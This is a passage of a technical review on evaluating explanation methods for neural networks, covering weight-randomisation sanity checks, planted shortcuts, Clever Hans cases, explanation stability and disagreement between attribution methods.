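Deletion and retraining tests evaluate explanations of networks whose workings nobody knows. Researchers can get closer to a known answer by altering a network or its training data. A faithful explanation should change when they erase what the network has learned, and it should show a feature they have planted if the network comes to rely on it.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

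In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests to check whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

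Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each step on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

Even with many layers randomised, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the pixel's brightness is a factor in every score. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero and bright pixels tend to have large positive or negative scores, whatever the slopes are. A heatmap that shows only the size of the scores hides the scrambled signs.

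Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. The output looked strikingly like a Guided Backprop map. To see why, they analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. In a uniform area the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient doesn't vary, but at an edge the pattern of active units changes and the edge shows up in the map. They warn that because edges often coincide with the parts people expect to matter, an observer who reads them as an explanation risks confirmation bias, though they did not test this on observers.

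The study included no perturbation methods, so the failures it found are weak evidence about them. Occlusion scores are calculated directly from the network's outputs, so they must depend on its weights, unlike Guided Backprop's. The little direct evidence available is consistent with this. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) repeated the weight test with more methods, and LIME and SHAP were among those that did better. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which proposes a method based on Shapley values, reports that every method it compared passed full randomisation, though on a small network and synthetic pictures. However, a method can pass this test and still give misleading scores. If a network answers "crossword puzzle" whenever a picture contains black squares, covering parts of the picture with black squares would produce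 misleading occlusion scores, but randomising the weights would still change them.

### Objections to the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures confounded the weight test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network may respond to it. The correct map for the trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps can look alike even if the method is sound.

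They therefore designed tasks in which the right map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five categories. The network was about 77% accurate. In the example maps, both plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for an untrained one. In another task, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some pictures of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

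So Guided Backprop can reflect what a network has learned. The demonstration covers two methods and relies mostly on looking at example maps, evidence that the original study treated as unreliable. For ordinary photographs, the Guided Backprop map still looks much the same with and without training. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the check but consider the check too weak to choose between methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly concludes that a verdict applies to a particular combination of method, model and task.

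A second objection concerns the scoring. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed that Guided Backprop does badly in the weight test but well in deletion tests. They blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation tracked the network's output much better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

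Part of their explanation is that the weight test rewards noise. It often measures the likeness of two maps A and B by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A "method" that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get top marks. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues think that this helps them.

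Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of a network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. The same holds for occlusion, since covering something that the lower layers ignore changes nothing. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. If two equally large groups of units differ tenfold in activation, random weights give the weaker group the larger contribution only about 3% of the time, according to a formula derived by Binder and colleagues. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so maps that stayed similar were correct.

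Binder and colleagues recommend the check only as a yes-or-no test of whether a map responds to the weights at all. They concede that deletion tests also have faults. Most of the group helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which the argument favours, but the point about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on which method benefits. The 2018 results are still good evidence that some maps can look convincing without reflecting training, but they do little to show that plain gradients are better than Guided Backprop.

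### A planted background

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason. Researchers can plant one to test whether explanations expose it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network classified pictures of skies and forests without animals with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

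They compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal mask, which gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. They also used a relaxed mask, which weights the ideal one by the method's own map of the empty background. Averages over 190 pictures for some of the methods were:

| Method | SSIM with ideal mask | SSIM with relaxed mask |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
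| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| SmoothGrad, variance | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The two perturbation methods did about as well as the gradient methods. Guided Backprop matched them, although it fails the weight test. The last two rows show the variants that clearly beat a random ranking in ROAR. Here they score close to zero against the ideal mask but highest against the relaxed one. The relaxed mask is a weak standard, because it partly compares each method with itself. But the ideal mask may be too strict, since a network that recognises a forest from a few bamboo stems doesn't need the rest.

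The methods were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and compared the maps for a mislabelled training picture with maps from a network that had learned the picture's correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would hardly help someone spot the error. Influence functions, which rank the training pictures by how much each one affects the network's error on a given picture, looked more promising. In a small trial, someone using this ranking to find a mislabelled example would have had to check 11% of the training set on average.

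Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants said that the second network's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected networks with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. A network that relies on backgrounds usually predicts the right breed, so users can detect the fault only from the map.

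### Shortcuts the user does not know about

Scoring a map against a mask of the shortcut requires knowing where the shortcut is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user does not know this. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three artefacts in a single class: a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, a hospital's tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

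To verify that a network relied on an artefact, the researchers added the artefact to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the artefact, they called the network reliant. For a clean network, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every artefact and class. They tested four gradient methods but not occlusion, LIME or SHAP.

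When a picture contained the tag, maps from reliant networks did highlight it. So did maps from clean networks. The table gives the SSIM between maps of tagged pictures and a mask that marks only the tag:

| Method | Hands, reliant | Hands, clean | Dogs, reliant | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
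| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, a bright tag in the heatmap was almost no indication of whether the network used it, and with plain gradients the clean network's maps even matched the mask slightly better. An engineer who already suspected the tag could easily take such a map as confirmation. All four methods did poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. A heatmap can highlight a blurred background without showing that the blur is what matters.

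For the unknown case, Adebayo and colleagues used pictures without the artefact and compared the reliant network's maps with the clean network's. High similarity would mean that nothing in the maps could alert the user. For the tag, the similarity (SSIM) was between 0.64 and 0.75 with Guided Backprop and between 0.32 and 0.42 with the other three methods. The paper concludes that the methods do not reveal an unknown artefact. But by its own rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means only weak similarity, so the maps differed considerably for three of the four methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which evaluates explanations with a different score, argues that some of them may help to detect unknown shortcuts. Neither result establishes what a user would notice, because someone who checks a single network has no clean copy to compare it with, and an odd-looking map would not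 identify the fault.

The same study tested TCAV, the concept method by Kim and colleagues, on the hand X-rays. The concepts were the artefacts themselves and anatomical features such as the wrist and particular finger joints. When the researchers tested the artefacts as concepts, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between reliant and clean networks. This does not prove that there was no difference, but it fits TCAV's dependence on concepts that the user supplies. Adebayo and colleagues note that ACE, which finds its own concepts, should detect a tag but not a blur, because it looks for concepts among segments of the picture.

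Training-point rankings had a similar limit. If the test picture had a tag, the pictures that influence functions ranked highest tended to have tags too, but the user had to choose a tagged test picture first.

Two hundred people took part in the accompanying experiment, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told one group about possible artefacts and left the other uninformed. Everyone rated a dog-breed classifier on the same scale from 1 to 5, with the following medians:

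| Explanation | Clean, uninformed | Clean, informed | Reliant, uninformed | Reliant, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the reliant network. Uninformed participants did not reject it with any method, but all three explanations lowered their median rating of it from 4 to 3, and SmoothGrad and TCAV did so without lowering the clean network's rating. Adebayo and colleagues call the explanations ineffective in this group, but "raised some doubt" would describe the medians better. Been Kim, who led the development of TCAV, co-wrote this study and both of the earlier ones by Adebayo and colleagues. The result favours her method only where the user already knows what to test for, as she and her co-authors openly acknowledge.

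In a similar experiment on text, described by Sarpong and Commey, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues planted known words as shortcuts, verified that the trained classifier used them, and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words near the top. How well the methods did depended on the task and the kind of shortcut. Another common test, which compares attributions with the words that human annotators marked as evidence, measures only plausibility.

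### Birds with removable parts

In all these studies the researchers knew that a network used an artefact, but not how much each part of a picture contributed. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset for measuring that. A program draws cartoon birds from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allows 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as species. Because the program draws the whole scene, it can redraw a bird without its beak and leave no grey patch behind.

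A bird without a beak would still be out-of-distribution for a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore included incomplete birds in the training set and counted every species that fits the remaining parts as a correct answer, so the altered pictures are no longer out-of-distribution.

The dataset comes with several tests, two of which show what "the right answer" can mean:

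- In the single-deletion test, the program removes one part at a time and records how far the score for the species falls. The explanation's score for a part, such as the sum of its pixel scores, should correlate with that fall.
- The synthetic-data check uses the smallest sets of parts that identify a species. If a certain beak and tail occur together in only one species, those two parts are sufficient, and an explanation that highlights only the beak gets a mark of 1/2.

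The single deletion test works like occlusion, except that it removes a part from the drawing instead of covering it with a grey square. A perturbation method that removed parts as cleanly as the drawing program does would get a perfect score by definition, so for occlusion the test mainly measures the harm done by crude masks. Like occlusion, the test also misses the importance of interchangeable features. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, the test gives both a "true" importance of zero. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. They applied the tests to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including perturbation methods, gradient methods and networks designed to explain themselves, and they advise caution in comparing such different kinds of explanation.

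Researchers can know how a dataset was generated without knowing how a network trained on it makes its decisions. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, and treats the shape as the correct attribution map. A map that credits the background is clearly wrong, because the background carries no information about the class. But the network may need only one corner of a triangle, so treating the whole shape as correct is an assumption. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only for models built by hand, because a trained network may have found another solution. However, a handmade model may be unlike anything that training produces.

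Other recent benchmarks design the data and also measure the network. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines importance by intervening on the inputs, which are images, time series or tables. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests concept explanations by varying the strength of a shortcut. It pastes a coloured block, one colour per class, into between 0% and 100% of the training pictures and trains a separate classifier at each rate. As the classifiers rely more on the block, their accuracy on pictures without it should fall, and so should the scores of real concepts. This tests whether an explanation follows a gradual change, which comparing one reliant network with one clean one cannot do. But the reported correlations cover only four shortcut rates, so they are imprecise. On tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method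 was best under all conditions, and it recommends measuring a method's accuracy for the case at hand instead of choosing by reputation.

### A horse's source tag and the markings on X-rays

Attributions have also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. Researchers call a model with such a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse from around 1900 that seemed able to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he could not see them.

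The best-known case in machine learning comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. For many horse photographs, the resulting map highlighted a line of text at the edge of the picture naming its source. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and those of horses carried such copyright marks unusually often. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had overlooked the marks for many years.

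The gradient-like map only suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, since maps from clean networks can highlight a tag as well. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, it classified the picture as a horse.

This case is hard to reconcile with the claim that attributions cannot reveal an unknown shortcut, but the conditions differ. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so anyone who looked through enough maps would come across it, whereas the 2022 measure for unknown shortcuts used only pictures without the artefact. Users can discover a shortcut they did not expect if it is visible and occurs in the pictures they inspect, but they will probably miss one that is invisible or absent from those pictures.

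DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Attribution maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Such shortcuts were easy to learn because the positive and negative X-rays in the training data largely came from different places.

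Here too, DeGrave and colleagues needed more than heatmaps. They tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, where performance dropped. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* notes that they also used generative adversarial networks, image generators that can alter a negative X-ray to resemble a positive one. The changes show which differences separate the two groups. DeGrave and colleagues add that a good result at another hospital would not have ruled out reliance on a shortcut, because that hospital's X-rays may contain the same one.

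Some shortcuts in this field have no location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searches for them without heatmaps, by training networks to respond to a single property, such as sharpness, and checking whether that property alone separates positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. Like TCAV, this approach finds only properties that someone has thought to test.

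## How explanations change with small changes, settings and methods

Two of the three studies behind the 2019 claim of unreliability found that explanations changed even when the network's prediction did not. Both tested gradient-based and related methods. Later studies extended the tests to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, and showed that scores also depend on the user's settings and choice of method.

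### A shift that the network cancels out

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that read handwritten digits. The first took pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. If a unit in that layer computes w·x + b and the shift is m, the new constant is b − w·m, and

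w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

The later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the two networks give the same output for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should be the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

Plain gradients and Guided Backprop satisfied input invariance: their explanations stayed the same when a constant shift was added to the inputs and the model was adjusted to give the same predictions. Layer-wise relevance propagation and the gradient multiplied by the input did not. Integrated Gradients failed with a zero baseline but passed with a black one.

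A model with one pixel shows why. Let f(x) = 2x and let the pixel be 0.8, so gradient times input is 2 · 0.8 = 1.6. Subtracting 1 from the pixel makes it −0.2, and changing the model to 2x + 2 keeps the output at 1.6. But gradient times input is now 2 · (−0.2) = −0.4. If the pixel is measured from black, which the shift moves from 0 to −1, the score is 2 · (−0.2 − (−1)) = 1.6 again.

The problem arises because zero represents black in one network's input and white in the other's. Kindermans and colleagues did not test occlusion, but covering part of the image with a square of zeros would cause the same problem. Choosing the baseline by colour rather than by numerical value solves this for a uniform shift.

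A black baseline doesn't protect Integrated Gradients from every shift. When Kindermans and colleagues added a faint hand-drawn cat to every digit and adjusted the network to cancel its effect, several methods produced maps with a visible cat in them, including Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Adding the cat to the baseline as well would have removed it from the Integrated Gradients map. The experiment therefore shows how much these methods depend on a suitable baseline, which is a narrower finding than that they are unreliable. Still, someone has to notice the problem before they can correct it. Kindermans and colleagues point out that anyone would spot a cat in a heatmap of a digit, but that the equivalent in sound or text would be hard to see.

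### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed the images but not the network. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and computed importance maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. Then they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For all three methods, on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels remained in the top 1,000, although the predicted class stayed the same.

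Ghorbani and colleagues add that random changes altered small pockets within the maps but did not substantially alter their overall shape. If a cat's head is bright in the map before and after the change, a viewer will draw the same conclusion, even though different pixels inside the head now rank highest.

Changes designed to disrupt the map had a larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, such a change moved the bright area from the truck to a cloud above it, but the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

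For plain gradients the cause is curvature. If φ(x) is the gradient at x and δ is a small change to the picture, then

φ(x + δ) − φ(x) ≈ H·δ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast each slope changes as each pixel changes. In a linear model H is zero and the map never changes. In a curved model, tiny changes to very many pixels can add up to a large change in the slopes, and the maps for the small CIFAR10 pictures were indeed more stable than those for ImageNet.

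Perturbation methods entered the comparison with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They measure instability by the worst case near an input:

L(x) = max over x′ within distance ε of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where φ is now the list of scores from any method. A value of 5 means that the scores can change five times as much as the input. No value is right for every purpose, so they only compare methods with each other. They set ε to 0.1 and searched for the worst neighbour with 200 trials per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP.

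LIME and SHAP were stable when they explained a linear classifier, but for a small neural network their scores differed considerably between some neighbouring points. When a little noise was added to images of handwritten digits, the network's probabilities barely changed, but the LIME and occlusion maps changed dramatically in some cases. Small changes affected all seven methods, LIME most of all, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that perturbation methods are more prone to instability than gradient methods. Gradient maps can be unstable too. A hardly visible change to one photograph of a bull mastiff produced a very different gradient map, although the network's probability only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

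LIME's random sampling worsens its result on this measure, independently of the input. Suppose two runs of LIME on the same picture differ by 0.05 because of this sampling. If the search compares two pictures that are 0.01 apart, the noise alone gives a ratio of 5. Part of LIME's poor result may therefore be due to its settings.

The evidence on SHAP for text is limited. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms, each with a probability of 20%. They report that SHAP explanations of the language model BERT became 10% to 14% less consistent. But their score compares different sentences that have the same label, such as two positive reviews, while a test of stability would need to compare each sentence with its own paraphrase.

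### Seeds, sample sizes and patches

Scores can also change when the input stays the same. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design, because every call draws a new set of altered copies of the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* reports that Lee and colleagues saw LIME colour the superpixels of an image differently from one run to the next, and that they proposed showing people an aggregate of several runs.

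SHAP's estimates vary for the same reason. In the network that needs only one visible ear to recognise a cat, an ear adds either 1 or 0 in each random order, so the older SHAP estimator in effect averages coin tosses. The standard deviation of its estimate over n orders is 0.5/√n, or about 0.07 for 50 orders. Because it estimates each ear's score separately, the two scores would differ by 0.1 or more in over a third of runs, although the network treats the ears alike. With 5,000 orders, a gap that large would practically never occur.

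Fixing the random seed makes such a result repeatable but no more accurate, because it only selects one of the possible results. Running the explanation again with several different seeds shows how large the sampling error is, and drawing more samples reduces it.

Taking more samples doesn't remove differences caused by settings that change what is being measured, such as the size of the grey square or LIME's kernel width. The choice of superpixels can also change the ranking. Suppose the head contributes 0.6 to the "cat" score and the tail 0.3, and the effects simply add up. With one superpixel for each part, the head ranks first. If the program that divides the picture cuts the head into three pieces that contribute equally, each piece scores 0.2 and the tail ranks first. The network hasn't changed, but someone who reads only the top entry would now conclude that it recognises cats by their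 tails.

Another setting is the path by which a method goes from an empty picture to the full one. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) took pairs of photographs with the same object and different backgrounds, revealed both gradually, and recorded how far the model's outputs differed at each stage. Changing only the path raised the total difference by nearly 80%. Differences in the same direction as the final one barely changed, while those from pairs whose full pictures gave almost the same output grew to more than four times their size. Much of the total therefore reflected how models respond to partly revealed pictures, so a method that adds up these responses could assign importance to a background that hardly affects the output for the full picture. The experiment covered 72 models, but its purpose was to demonstrate the paper's own method for separating these responses.

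### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked how often people run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all thought that raw scores from different methods couldn't be compared, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One participant described a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

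Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

Rank agreement counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and signed rank agreement also requires the same sign. If one method ranks income, debt and age in that order and another ranks debt, income and age, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 1/3.

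The study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The sampling methods were run either until the scores settled or with far more samples than usual, so random seeds explain little of the study's findings.

Feature agreement looked fairly good on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, but COMPAS has only seven features. Any two five-feature lists must therefore share at least three, and two random lists would agree at 0.71 on average. Rank correlation over all seven features is more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, it was negative for at least several defendants, meaning the two methods ranked those defendants' features in roughly opposite orders.

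On news texts, the comparison covered each method's top 11 words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same position in both lists (a rank agreement below 0.1). Random rankings would score about 0.02, since an average text had about 44 words.

The methods agreed both most and least on photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP, working on the same superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had one of 0.001. The agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP doesn't show that they are right, because both rely on masked copies and will inherit any missingness bias.

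Much of the disagreement on tabular data is between methods that measure slopes and methods that measure contributions. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure slopes, agreed with each other. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which measure contributions, also agreed with each other, but each disagreed with both slope methods. The same difference reversed the ranking of the two investments in Ancona and colleagues' example. In such cases both explanations can be correct, and the user has to decide whether to ask about slopes or contributions.

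Few users seem to resolve it that way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to about 25 people, roughly half from universities and half from companies. In 68% of the answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers chose the examples to cover different levels of disagreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. In 86% of responses about which explanation they would rely on and why, participants gave an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or had no answer. When choosing between plain gradients and SmoothGrad, they picked SmoothGrad or neither.

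*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree about a model while they train it. This could spare users some confusing choices between explanations. However, it cannot settle a conflict about a model already in use, and two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

Some differences between explanation methods appear even when the input is unrelated to the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to classify meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas. The labels were also random, and the trained models did no better than chance. If neither the model nor the method is biased toward certain positions, the top-ranked token should appear in each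 of the 20 positions equally often.

Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for the greatest possible. For the strings of full stops and commas, with ten training runs per model, the results were:

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
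| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The plain gradient strongly favoured the beginning of the sequence in ModernBERT, but not when each sequence was a shuffled set of different punctuation marks. On those sequences, it scored only 0.05 for favouring particular positions but 0.56 for favouring particular marks. LIME scored 0.23 for favouring particular marks, and Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring words, scored 0.22. Explanations of ModernBERT generally showed weaker position preferences than those of BERT and stronger preferences for particular tokens.

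Kamp and colleagues also joined three real sentences, each describing a cause and its effect, in all six possible orders. The models learned to recognise causal text almost perfectly. Over the six orders, the most important word should fall in the first, second and third sentence equally often. With BERT, the explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence. With ModernBERT, the departure from this even split for causal texts was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for Partition SHAP.

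These numbers do not necessarily reflect errors in the methods, because a model that has learned nothing useful still computes something. If ModernBERT's output happens to be steepest at the first token, a gradient that points there is faithful. Kamp and colleagues accept that their measure mixes the model's preferences with the method's. They argue that at least some methods must add their own, because the preferences differ between methods on the same trained model. This argument is weaker than it seems, because slopes and contributions can differ without either being wrong. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method furthest from the others was the furthest from an even spread in all six comparisons of position and in four of six comparisons of tokens. They cautiously suggest that an explanation that differs from the others is more likely to be unreliable.

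### Whether a changing explanation is wrong

A correct explanation can change even when the prediction hardly does, although tests with altered inputs usually count a changed explanation as a fault if the prediction stayed the same. The function g from the discussion of the impossibility theorem is an example. It equals 3x up to x = 1 and 4 − x after that. Between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, the output only goes from 2.97 to 2.99, but the slope goes from 3 to −1. The gradient is right at both points, and an explanation of the slope that stayed the same would be wrong at one of them. Occlusion with a baseline of 0 gives 2.97 and 2.99, which is stable and also right, because it measures the feature's contribution.

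Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between their 2017 gradient maps to the network, not to the method, since the maps correctly described the network's slopes before and after the change. They still think the difference matters, because a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy needs one that stays similar for nearly identical scans.

Mathematical results also link unstable explanations to steep models. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that if the model's slope never exceeds G and the sampled noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance r changes the SmoothGrad scores by at most G·r/(2σ). The same limit holds for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. More noise therefore guarantees more stable scores, but the scores then describe a wider neighbourhood and are less specific to the input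 itself. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove comparable guarantees for SHAP and RISE in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*. The smoother the model, the higher the guaranteed probability that similar inputs get similar explanations.

How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies on the object in a photograph and, in some photographs, also on background noise. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to see the noise, even if it makes the maps erratic. Someone who wants to learn about the objects would rather see only the features that the classifier uses consistently.

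*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared the stability and accuracy of three explanation methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes models, which are simple enough to provide a correct explanation for comparison. LIME was the least stable of the three but gave the most accurate explanations. These models are far simpler than a neural network, but the result is enough to show that a more stable method can be less accurate.

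A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. For example, a heatmap that always highlighted the centre of the picture would pass every stability test. Dylan Slack and colleagues also showed in 2020 that a developer can build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to stop blaming the method for the network's behaviour by changing which inputs count as similar. In their definition, x̃ is similar to x if

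|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ,

where F is the raw score of the predicted class. The second condition is the usual one, that the pictures are close. The first adds that the network must respond to them in nearly the same way. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel produced pictures close to the original, yet the network misclassified about half of them, so it clearly did not treat them as similar.

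To find suitable pictures, they trained a separate image generator for each original. They then averaged how much the explanations of the generated pictures differed from the explanation of the original. They tested gradient methods and related methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation on digits, CIFAR10 and chest X-rays, but did not test LIME, SHAP or occlusion. For each dataset they used one well-trained network and one poorly trained one. An older measure, which uses neighbouring images from the training data, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good CIFAR10 network and fourth on the poor one. The new measure ranked all the methods in the same order for both networks.

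SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but did worst on fidelity. Fidelity was measured by how well a method's scores predicted the effect of removing sets of pixels. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable but more faithful. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether trained networks force a trade-off between stability and fidelity. SmoothGrad's averaging would produce one, since it smooths away real changes in slope along with noise. But the fidelity test removes pixels, and Han and colleagues showed that such tests favour methods that work by removal.

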